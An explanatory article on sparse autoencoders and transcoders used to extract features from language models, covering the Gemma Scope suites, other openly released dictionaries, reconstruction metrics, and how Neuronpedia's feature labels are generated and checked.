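# Feature labels on Neuronpedia and in openly released sparse dictionaries

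## Sparse dictionaries, features and labels

Neuronpedia is a public website that catalogues the internal parts of openly available language models. Each part has its own page, with a short text label describing what the part responds to and tools for checking that description. Most entries are features, which are directions that researchers have extracted from a model's internal numbers by training a second, small network on them. A laboratory can publish its directions as a dictionary, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, and anyone can then look up a feature, read its label and try it on their own text.

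Labelling features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs as well as what it outputs. A catalogue of feature labels is meant to let people use each other's findings without having to rediscover them. Whether it does depends on what a feature is and how it gets its label.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. A neuron is one built-in unit in the middle of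 an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

Neurons in a language model are occasionally interpretable on their own, but often they are not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An accurate label for it would list unrelated things, and someone who saw the neuron fire still wouldn't know which of them was present.

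The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in very small networks that had to represent five input features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

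Superposition causes interference between features. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like weak activity in several others. This does little harm if features seldom occur together, and a space of many dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it is why people began looking for directions instead of neurons.

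### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$, which has $n$ numbers, into a code $f$ with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

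A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero, so most entries of $f$ are zero on any one token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in $f$, sums the results and adds a constant. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions for their 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors.

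Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes codes that use too much of the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting the second term's weight relative to the first. In early SAEs, $S(f)$ was the L1 norm, the sum of the code's entries. Gemma Scope uses the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries.

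A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a place in a model has only two units, whose values may be negative, and the model uses it for three concepts with these directions:

- Korean text: $(0.6,\ 0.8)$
- HTTP requests: $(0.6,\ -0.8)$
- academic citations: $(-1,\ 0)$

Suppose also that training has found these directions, the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, the constants are zero and $\sigma$ is ReLU. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction.

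| What the token carries | Activations $x$ | Encoder sums (Korean, HTTP, citation) | Code $f$ | Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, strength 5 | (3, 4) | 5, −1.4, −3 | (5, 0, 0) | (3, 4) |
| HTTP, strength 5 | (3, −4) | −1.4, 5, −3 | (0, 5, 0) | (3, −4) |
| Citation, strength 3 | (−3, 0) | −1.8, −1.8, 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (−3, 0) |
| Korean 5 and citation 3 | (0, 4) | 3.2, −3.2, 0 | (3.2, 0, 0) | (1.92, 2.56) |

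The first unit has a value of 3 for both Korean text and an HTTP request, so it cannot distinguish them by itself, but the full code does. In the last row, Korean text and a citation occur together, and this simple encoder fails. It sets the citation entry to zero, and the squared reconstruction error is 5.76. The code (5, 0, 3) would have reconstructed the activations exactly. The encoder does not produce this code because the Korean and citation directions point partly away from each other, so each concept lowers the other's sum. This kind of encoder works best when concepts with partly opposing directions rarely occur together.

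An L1 penalty also makes feature values slightly too small. For the Korean token with $\lambda = 1$, the exact code has an error of 0 and a penalty of 5, for a total of 5. If the encoder produces 4.5 instead, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the total falls to 4.75. Training minimises this total and therefore favours the smaller value, which Barez and colleagues call the shrinkage effect. An L0 penalty avoids this because it is the same for 4.5 as for 5, but a count provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. Lieberum and colleagues therefore pair it with JumpReLU, an activation function that leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and they approximate the missing gradients.

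The L1 penalty can also be lowered without any gain in sparsity. Doubling the length of the Korean direction and halving its code to 2.5 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the penalty in half. SAE training usually prevents this by fixing every direction at length 1.

A feature is one entry of a dictionary, with its direction and its activation value on each token. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the term "latent", because earlier papers used "feature" for both the learned entry and the concept that the model itself supposedly represents, and it is an open question how closely the two correspond. Each learned feature belongs to one dictionary, and each dictionary to one place in one model, so feature 300 of one dictionary is unrelated to feature 300 of another.

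### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder and a different target. An SAE receives activations and reproduces those same activations. A transcoder receives what goes into an MLP and reproduces what the MLP puts out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

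where $x$ is the MLP's input, $z(x)$ the sparse code and $TC(x)$ the transcoder's output. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the output when it does.

The change of target lets researchers trace influence through the MLP. Ignoring attention, the contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 5 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 2. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product is fixed for each pair of features. SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such constant, because the strength of their connection depends on the state of all the neurons in between.

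A transcoder only imitates a layer of the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, repeats a caution from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism. One proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's, as well as between their outputs. A label on a transcoder feature describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it faithfully.

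### How a feature gets a label

Training produces only numbers, so the labels have to be added afterward. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the model over a large body of text and keep the snippets on which the feature fires most strongly, called its top-activating examples. A person or a language model then writes a label, a few words describing what the snippets have in common.

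Dunefsky and colleagues did this by hand for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, and no pattern in one transcoder feature and four SAE features. With samples of 50, this difference is too small to be strong evidence that transcoder features are more readable. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later compared the two kinds with automated scores and found transcoder features significantly more interpretable. The hand counts don't measure whether the patterns people saw were the right ones. Among the features with a clear pattern, 16 of the 38 from the SAE and 6 of the 41 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context.

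A second way to interpret a transcoder feature is to compute from the weights how strongly each token in the model's vocabulary would directly activate it, which requires no text to be run through the model. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. A third way is to intervene on the feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes labelling transcoder features by hand from their top examples, then setting a feature's activation to zero to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the label.

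A label can therefore describe what activates a feature, what the feature does once active, or both. Bricken and colleagues wanted a good dictionary to support both descriptions, and wanted the two to agree. Top-activating examples are evidence only of what activates a feature, and only for its strongest activations.

### What would make a label reusable

People who reverse-engineer software have had a working system of shared labels for years. A compiled program normally lacks the names its programmers gave to functions and variables. A disassembler turns the machine code into readable instructions, a decompiler reconstructs something close to source code, and the analyst adds names along the way. Hex-Rays, the company behind the disassembler IDA, gives the example of renaming a variable from "v3" to "counter", which makes a function easier to follow. Ghidra is a similar tool. Its manual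 page *Decompiler Window* says that any renaming makes every open window decompile its function again with the latest labels, so a function's new name appears wherever the displayed code calls it.

Analysts can then share the name with other people. Hex-Rays' *Overview* of its Lumina server describes a shared store of function names, prototypes and comments. Lumina identifies each function by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the function, so an analyst who opens a different program containing the same function gets the name somebody else worked out. The public collection has 50 million curated signatures. When two users submit different descriptions of one function, the server scores both, keeps the better one and retains the history.

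In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, Olah compared a neural network's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its features to the program's variables. Olah added that a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables before anyone can say what each variable means. A sparse dictionary divides activations into features, and a label names each feature. Four conditions must hold for a label to be as useful as a name in Lumina.

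A feature label has to be accurate, because an analyst who doubts it can't read the feature the way they could read a function. The label is a guess from examples, and the feature may fire on texts the label doesn't cover or fail to fire on texts it does. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite error, called absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S does not fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Scoring experiments provide evidence about a label's accuracy, especially those in which a judge model uses only the label to identify which texts activate the feature. Inspecting activations by hand also helps, especially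 weak ones. Testing claims about what a feature does requires interventions, and Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects stay within the concept.

The label must also distinguish its feature from similar ones. Dictionaries contain near-duplicates, and larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits helpfully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or unhelpfully into detectors for the word in any context. "Bank" could be a true label for all of these. Their index numbers still differ, but a user who searches by words sees only the labels. A scoring experiment tests this condition if its non-matching texts include some that activate the feature's neighbours.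 If the non-matching texts are random, a vague label can score well. Comparing neighbouring features by hand and measuring how closely their directions align can also help assess whether a label is specific enough.

The comparison with software is weakest on persistence. A function exists in the program before any analyst opens it, and its hash is the same for everyone, whereas a feature exists only once somebody trains a dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed, although frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. Retraining experiments are the direct evidence on persistence. The platform's record also matters, to a lesser extent, because later users can only use a label if its dictionary and page remain available.

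Finally, the label has to save a later user work. A label could meet the other conditions and still be useless if the user could have got the same result faster by prompting the model or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier for one chosen concept. Tests against these baselines provide evidence on this, as do case reports in which researchers started from labels that others had written. Reports by the builders of dictionaries are weaker evidence because the builders are not the later users. Their reports establish which dictionaries exist and how well they reconstruct activations. A rough label can still meet this condition. If it leads a researcher to ten candidate pages, it has saved some work even if nine of them are wrong, provided that the researcher knows to check.

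## What the openly released dictionaries contain

People can share a label only if they use the same dictionary. Training one is expensive, so the features anyone can look up are largely those in the dictionaries that laboratories and independent researchers have released. Google DeepMind has produced two of the biggest suites, Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

### Gemma Scope

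Gemma Scope is a suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B), at three sites per layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. For the 27B model, they trained SAEs only on the residual stream at three layers. They also trained one set of transcoders for the 2B model and a few SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model.

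A dictionary's width is the number of features in it. Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries have about 16,000 features, and its widest, which exist for only a few layers, have about a million. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features between them, though the builders expected many features to overlap. Each SAE comes in several versions that differ in sparsity, which brings the total to over 2,000. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the dictionaries if they give credit. Few groups outside industry could have made such a suite, since it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

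The SAEs use JumpReLU. If a feature's encoder sum is $z$ and its learned threshold is $\theta$, then

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

where $H$ is 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1, a sum of 0.4 becomes 0 and a sum of 1.5 stays at 1.5. ReLU would have kept both. The main alternative is TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest sums on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK gives every token the same budget, so a token that carries a lot of information gets no more features than a comma. JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token. BatchTopK does too, because it applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens at once.

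### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make it, according to its announcement post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The technical paper of the same name, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), reports that every layer of every model has SAEs at the same three sites as in the first suite, and that every layer now has transcoders too. At four layers of each model, the builders tried more widths and sparsity levels, with up to a million features for the residual stream. For one combination of width and sparsity, they also released copies trained from different random seeds so that others can check whether the features recur.

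Many of the transcoders are skip-transcoders, which have an extra term:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of an MLP's computation is close to linear, so a single matrix could approximate it for every token. An ordinary transcoder has to use features for that part, but here $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles it and the features only have to cover the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The computation that $W_{\text{skip}}$ handles has no features, and so no labels.

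The suite has two kinds of dictionary that span several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs the residual stream at four layers together, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and the later ones. A cross-layer transcoder reconstructs the outputs of all the MLPs from their inputs. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and the suite has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

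These dictionaries partly address a labelling problem. McDougall and colleagues first tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, but this produced redundant features that represented roughly the same concept at different layers. They fixed this by selecting features from the earliest layer onward and, after each selection, removing the most similar feature from each later layer. All the copies still appear in searches of the single-layer dictionaries.

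For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the builders trained the finished base-model dictionaries further on conversations. They took users' prompts from two public datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies. Features with the same index number in different dictionaries are usually unrelated, but feature 300 of a chat dictionary started out as feature 300 of a base dictionary and may still resemble it. A label written for the base feature is therefore a reasonable first guess for the chat feature, though it has to be checked.

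A well-covered site in the residual stream has twelve dictionaries, one for each combination of four widths and three sparsity targets, and another twelve for the chat model. A label from one dictionary does not apply to the others. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,000 features and 30 to 60 active per token for most people looking for features, and skip-transcoders, perhaps at the 16,000 width, for tracing circuits. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one of the chat models, recommends the same sparsity and a width of either 64,000 or 256,000.

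### Matryoshka training

DeepMind trained the new SAEs with a version of Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. The general method treats one dictionary as several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which contains the smaller ones:

1. The builders pick some sizes, for example the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000.
2. The encoder computes one code for the activation vector, as usual.
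3. The decoder reconstructs the vector once for each size $m$, using only the first $m$ features.
4. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions, plus the usual sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left\lVert x - \left(W_{\text{dec}}^{1:m} f_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}\right) \right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Every reconstruction uses the first 1,000 features, and one uses only those features. The training loss is therefore lowest when the low index numbers go to features that are useful on many tokens.

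Suppose a dictionary has three features and the model processes two kinds of token equally often: "dog", with activations (4, 3), and "cat", with activations (4, −3), which share the first number. In ordinary training, the solution with the lowest loss has one feature for dogs and one for cats, because a single active feature can then reconstruct each token exactly. No feature fires on animals in general. Suppose training also includes a second reconstruction that can use only feature 1. If feature 1 is the dog feature, it reproduces dog tokens exactly but leaves a squared error of at least 23 on cat tokens, for an average of about 11.5. If it points in the shared direction (1, 0), the squared error is 9 on each. Feature 1 therefore becomes an animal feature, and the other two add the differences between dogs and cats. Each token now has two active features instead of one, so training favors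 this solution only if the sparsity penalty is small enough.

The same mechanism should reduce absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific feature's direction includes part of its own. In ordinary training, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" if a more specific feature does. In Matryoshka training, this increases the loss if the specific feature has a high index, because the smaller reconstructions exclude that feature and so would not represent "short" at all.

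McDougall and colleagues expected the low-index features to fire more often, because a feature's contribution to the loss is how often it fires times how much it contributes when it does. They found this in SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter base model, although training had not sorted the features strictly by frequency. This is indirect evidence that the low-index features are general, since a feature can fire often without standing for a broad concept. The announcement post says the technique resolved "certain flaws" in the first suite, but the technical paper still lists it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

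### Why DeepMind released a second suite

The DeepMind team had by then deprioritized basic research on SAEs after its own negative results on practical tasks. Google DeepMind acknowledged this in the announcement and said only that it still hoped the suite would be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues explain further that the quality of the open research that came from the first suite had encouraged them, and that more researchers were using SAEs and transcoders to trace how models carry out multi-step computations. The team was still interested in that work and in debugging strange model behaviour, but was less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE.

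The two papers' lists of open problems show the change. In the 2024 list, the first question under red-teaming SAEs was whether they find the "true" concepts in a model. The 2025 list began with a request for tasks on which people could measure SAEs against simple baselines. So the team had decided that other people might find the features useful, and the second release doesn't mean that it had come to trust them more.

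### Releases from other groups

In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues presented 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. SAEs cover three of the positions and transcoders cover the fourth. They trained the dictionaries with TopK at $K = 50$, then replaced the fixed count with a threshold that lets through 50 features on average, which turns the finished dictionaries into JumpReLU ones.

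In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of which are base models. The SAEs cover only the residual stream, and the team reported using them for steering, evaluation, data work and further training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate suite for chat versions of Qwen3.

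Smaller releases often come from one person. Neuronpedia hosts Andy Arditi's SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss, David Chanin's for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and one from the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B. It also has two single-layer dictionaries for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI: Chanin's *Olmo 3 7B SAE* and Bartosz Cywinski's, on the page *Olmo-3-1125-32B*. Gemma 4 has two more suites outside this group, one in shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) and one in Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability*.

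| Release | Builder | Model | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | JumpReLU SAEs at three sites; every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B; 16,000 to 1 million features; transcoders for 2B |
| Llama Scope (2024) | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs at three sites and transcoders; every layer; 32,000 or 128,000 features |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SAE for the chat model |
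| gpt-oss SAEs | Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20B | BatchTopK SAEs |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | JumpReLU SAEs at three sites and transcoders; every layer; 16,000 to 1 million features; crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | TopK SAEs; residual stream, every layer; 32,000 to 128,000 features |
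| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (2026) | *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3 chat models | JumpReLU SAEs at three sites; every layer |
| Gemma 4 SAEs and Qwen 3.5 SAEs | David Chanin | Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | SAEs |
| gemma-loupe (2026) | shaw | Gemma 4 E2B | SAEs for the 35 text layers |
| Gemma-4-31B SAE features | Kruger | Gemma 4 31B | TopK SAEs; all 60 layers; 43,008 features each |
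| Olmo 3 7B SAE | Chanin | Olmo 3 7B | Matryoshka SAE; residual stream, layer 16; 65,000 features |
| Olmo 3 32B SAE (2026) | Bartosz Cywinski | Olmo 3 32B | BatchTopK SAE; residual stream, layer 32; 131,000 features |

A dictionary can be released with most of its features unlabelled. Kruger's 60 dictionaries contain about 2.6 million features, and the release includes labels for 3,000 of them, or roughly one in 860.

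The releases also differ in whether anyone else could repeat the training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* compares them and reports that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope were trained on proprietary text, while Llama Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct suite were trained on public collections. Outsiders can still train new dictionaries for Gemma or Qwen models, but if the features differ from the released ones, they can't easily tell whether the text or the training run caused the difference.

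### What the builders measured

The builders of both Gemma Scope suites evaluate their dictionaries mainly with three numbers. The first is the average L0, the number of active features per token. The second is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the dictionary's error with the error from guessing the average activation vector $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

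The third is delta loss. The builders replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

The four tokens in the first section's toy table show what the first two numbers measure. Each token has one active feature, so the average L0 is 1. The squared errors add up to 5.76, and guessing the average vector (0.75, 1) every time would give 68.75, so the FVU is about 0.08. The dictionary missed one of the two citations even though this FVU looks good.

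He et al. measured delta loss for a 128,000-feature dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the base model's loss by 0.162. If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average (a geometric mean). The same dictionary raised the chat model's loss by 0.090. They warn that this doesn't make it a better fit for the chat model, because predictions on chat text may be harder to disturb. They also found that TopK SAEs needed about 50 active features per token, compared with about 150 for older SAEs with an L1 penalty, with no loss of accuracy.

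These measurements vary with the part of the model and the type of text. In both Gemma Scope suites, residual-stream SAEs had a higher delta loss than the MLP and attention SAEs, even though their FVU was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that a small error in the residual stream does more damage because everything later layers receive passes through it. Their transcoders also raised the loss more than MLP SAEs of equal sparsity, the reverse of what Dunefsky and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The first suite did best on formulaic mathematics. It did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, possibly because the training text was mostly English.

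A low FVU can also be misleading. In many models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the SAE misses 30% of the rest, the total FVU is only 0.03. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared the FVU outside the main direction with the total FVU for several public releases. The two were nearly equal in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05. In Gemma Scope 2 the median ratio was 2.1, so a reported FVU of 0.10 would typically mean about 0.21 outside that direction. The ratio for Qwen-Scope was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the extreme activations, as the Qwen Team had done in training.

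None of the three measures involves reading a feature's examples or its label. They also don't identify a unique set of features, because different sets can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Delisle and Tan show that under TopK there are infinitely many exact ways to reconstruct a signal that lies along one direction. Both Gemma Scope papers say that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

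The builders also ran some separate checks of readability, and the results hardly changed as reconstruction improved. McDougall et al. found that wider and less sparse dictionaries reconstructed activations better, with no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. He et al. gave GPT-4o the 20 text snippets that most strongly activated each of 768 random features, and had it describe each feature and rate how clear the pattern was. GPT-4o rated TopK features no higher than features from the older SAEs, even though the TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. The researchers inspected some of the features themselves and judged about 10% uninterpretable, in line with GPT-4o's ratings. But GPT-4o rated the features only on strong activations, and the researchers didn't test the descriptions on new text in this check.

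## What Neuronpedia holds and who wrote its labels

If a dictionary's builders don't label its features, Neuronpedia can use a language model to do so. The feature page lists the labelling method and the model, so readers can consider both when deciding how far to trust a label.

### A feature page

One example is feature 26336 in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Neuronpedia gives it the label "references to monkeys and other primates". According to the page's credits, an automated account called "@bot" requested the label, and GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive language model, wrote it using OpenAI's method, in which a model reads tokens paired with their activation values. The page also has the note "No Scores", meaning it has no measurement of how well the label fits the feature.

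Neuronpedia ran the model on 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 4.2 million tokens, to collect evidence about the feature. The page lists the feature's density as 0.078%, which would mean that it fired on about 3,300 tokens. A feature page shows the text snippets that activate the feature most strongly. For a feature in GPT-2 small that Neuronpedia labels "altogether", one snippet is "as he skipped the vote altogether to attend a Christmas party". Readers can quickly check a label against a few of these snippets.

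The page also lists promoted tokens, the ones whose probability the feature would raise most if it acted directly on the output. For the monkey feature, the top five are "fish", "izumab" (an ending of antibody drug names), "onomy", "raz" and "ards", none of which has much to do with primates. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the label describes what activates the feature. The feature is also in the model's first layer, so every later layer can change its contribution before it reaches the output.

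The live test is a better check. A visitor types in some text, and Neuronpedia runs the model on it and shows how strongly the feature fires on each token. For the monkey feature, a visitor could try "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", then near misses such as "monk" and "squirrel". The label would be too broad if the feature did not fire on "gorilla", and too narrow if it fired on "squirrel".

The page also lists the features with the most similar directions, which would include any near-duplicates, and shows how the feature's direction spreads over individual units. The largest unit accounts for only 0.8% of the monkey feature's direction, so this feature is not just a single unit. Visitors can generate a new label with a different method or model, write a comment, or add the feature to a list that other people can open. The monkey feature has no comments and is not in any list.

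Labels elsewhere on the site vary widely. GPT-4o mini also labeled the next feature in the same dictionary "subjects in various contexts", which could describe almost anything. A feature in Gemma 2 9B has the label "names of individuals and specific important entities", which isn't much narrower. Newer models write other kinds of labels. GPT-5 mini's label for a feature in gpt-oss-20b describes phrases with numeric percentages, especially in finance, which a visitor could test immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's label for a feature in Qwen3-32B is "Shawn, Dawn, Darren, dopamine", which leaves the reader to guess what the four words share. These few examples don't show how common each kind of label is.

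### Search, exports and private copies

Visitors can search Neuronpedia for a feature in two ways. They can search by meaning, which compares their words with the text of each label. A search for "apes" should find the monkey feature even though its label doesn't contain that word. They can also enter a text, and Neuronpedia runs the model on it and lists the features that fire most strongly, whatever their labels are.

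Searching by meaning is only as reliable as the labels. If a feature fires on apes but its label is "subjects in various contexts", someone who searches for apes won't find it. Entering a text about apes would find it, but the visitor would then have to read the feature's examples to see why it came up. This method works only if Neuronpedia has the model running. On the *Qwen3-32B* page, visitors can search the labels of the whole site or of one release, model or dictionary, but they can't search by entering a text. They can only request that Neuronpedia enable it.

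In March 2024, Neuronpedia launched an API that lets software use most of the site's functions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask people not to fetch features one at a time through the API, because the site limits the number of requests. People who want many features can download examples, labels and other data in bulk.

Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone could host a public or private copy of the site with their own model and dictionaries. People who host a copy can export what they produce, which Neuronpedia adds to a shared collection for others to import into their own copies. This makes the labels less dependent on one website, which matters because Neuronpedia runs on support from funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. If the site closed or replaced a label, anyone with an earlier export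 would still have the old version.

The address of each feature page consists of the model, the dictionary and the feature's index number, so researchers using the same dictionary reach the same page and can link to it or embed it in an article. Unlike Lumina's hashes, which match the same function across programs, these addresses can't match features across dictionaries. A very similar feature in a retrained dictionary gets a new address and starts without a label.

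*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Melissa Wessel that shows two feature pages side by side, for example one from the base version of Gemma 3 4B and one from the chat version. The tool is useful for Gemma Scope 2, whose chat dictionaries started out as copies of the base ones, but visitors still have to judge whether the two features are the same.

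### The 2023 game and the move to automated labels

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon became a game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and either voted for an existing label or wrote their own. A language model scored the new labels. Lin hoped the results would help train models to explain neurons accurately.

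The game collected over 10,000 labels, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model did the scoring, so this shows that players could write labels that worked better for that model. It is weaker evidence that a researcher would have found them more accurate.

With direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom, Lin closed the game in early 2024 and turned the site into a research tool, mainly for SAEs. Lin says the game served only one part of one research question. It was also too slow to keep up with the dictionaries. It had gathered 10,000 labels in roughly half a year, and at that rate labeling 60 million features would have taken about 3,000 years.

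By March 2025, according to Lin, the site had 11 models, over 60 million features, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion stored activations, or about 50 activations per feature. About 10 million features therefore had no label, or more if some features had several. Players wrote about 1 in 5,000 of the labels, assuming that the total included theirs and that few people wrote labels by hand after the game closed. Lin did not break the labels down by author, so the exact share is unknown, but language models had clearly written nearly all of them.

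Neuronpedia still asks the public for help, but two requests in 2026 were for work other than writing feature labels. In April, Lin and colleagues opened a crowdsourced catalogue of interpretability tools, papers and replications. A month later, Lin and Chanin asked for benchmarks, newly trained models and a write-up of an unexplained result.

### Labelling the Gemma Scope suites

Automated labelling is much faster than a game, but a large suite can still take months. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. On the demo page for this suite by McDougall and colleagues, Neuronpedia said it expected to finish uploading data and generating labels by January 26, 2026. On January 28, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that visitors could browse and search over 64 million features from ten Gemma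 3 models, but that some models still lacked pages and labels. The new target was February 14, and they promised an update in their next post. That post, published in April, doesn't mention the labels, so the work may have finished without an announcement.

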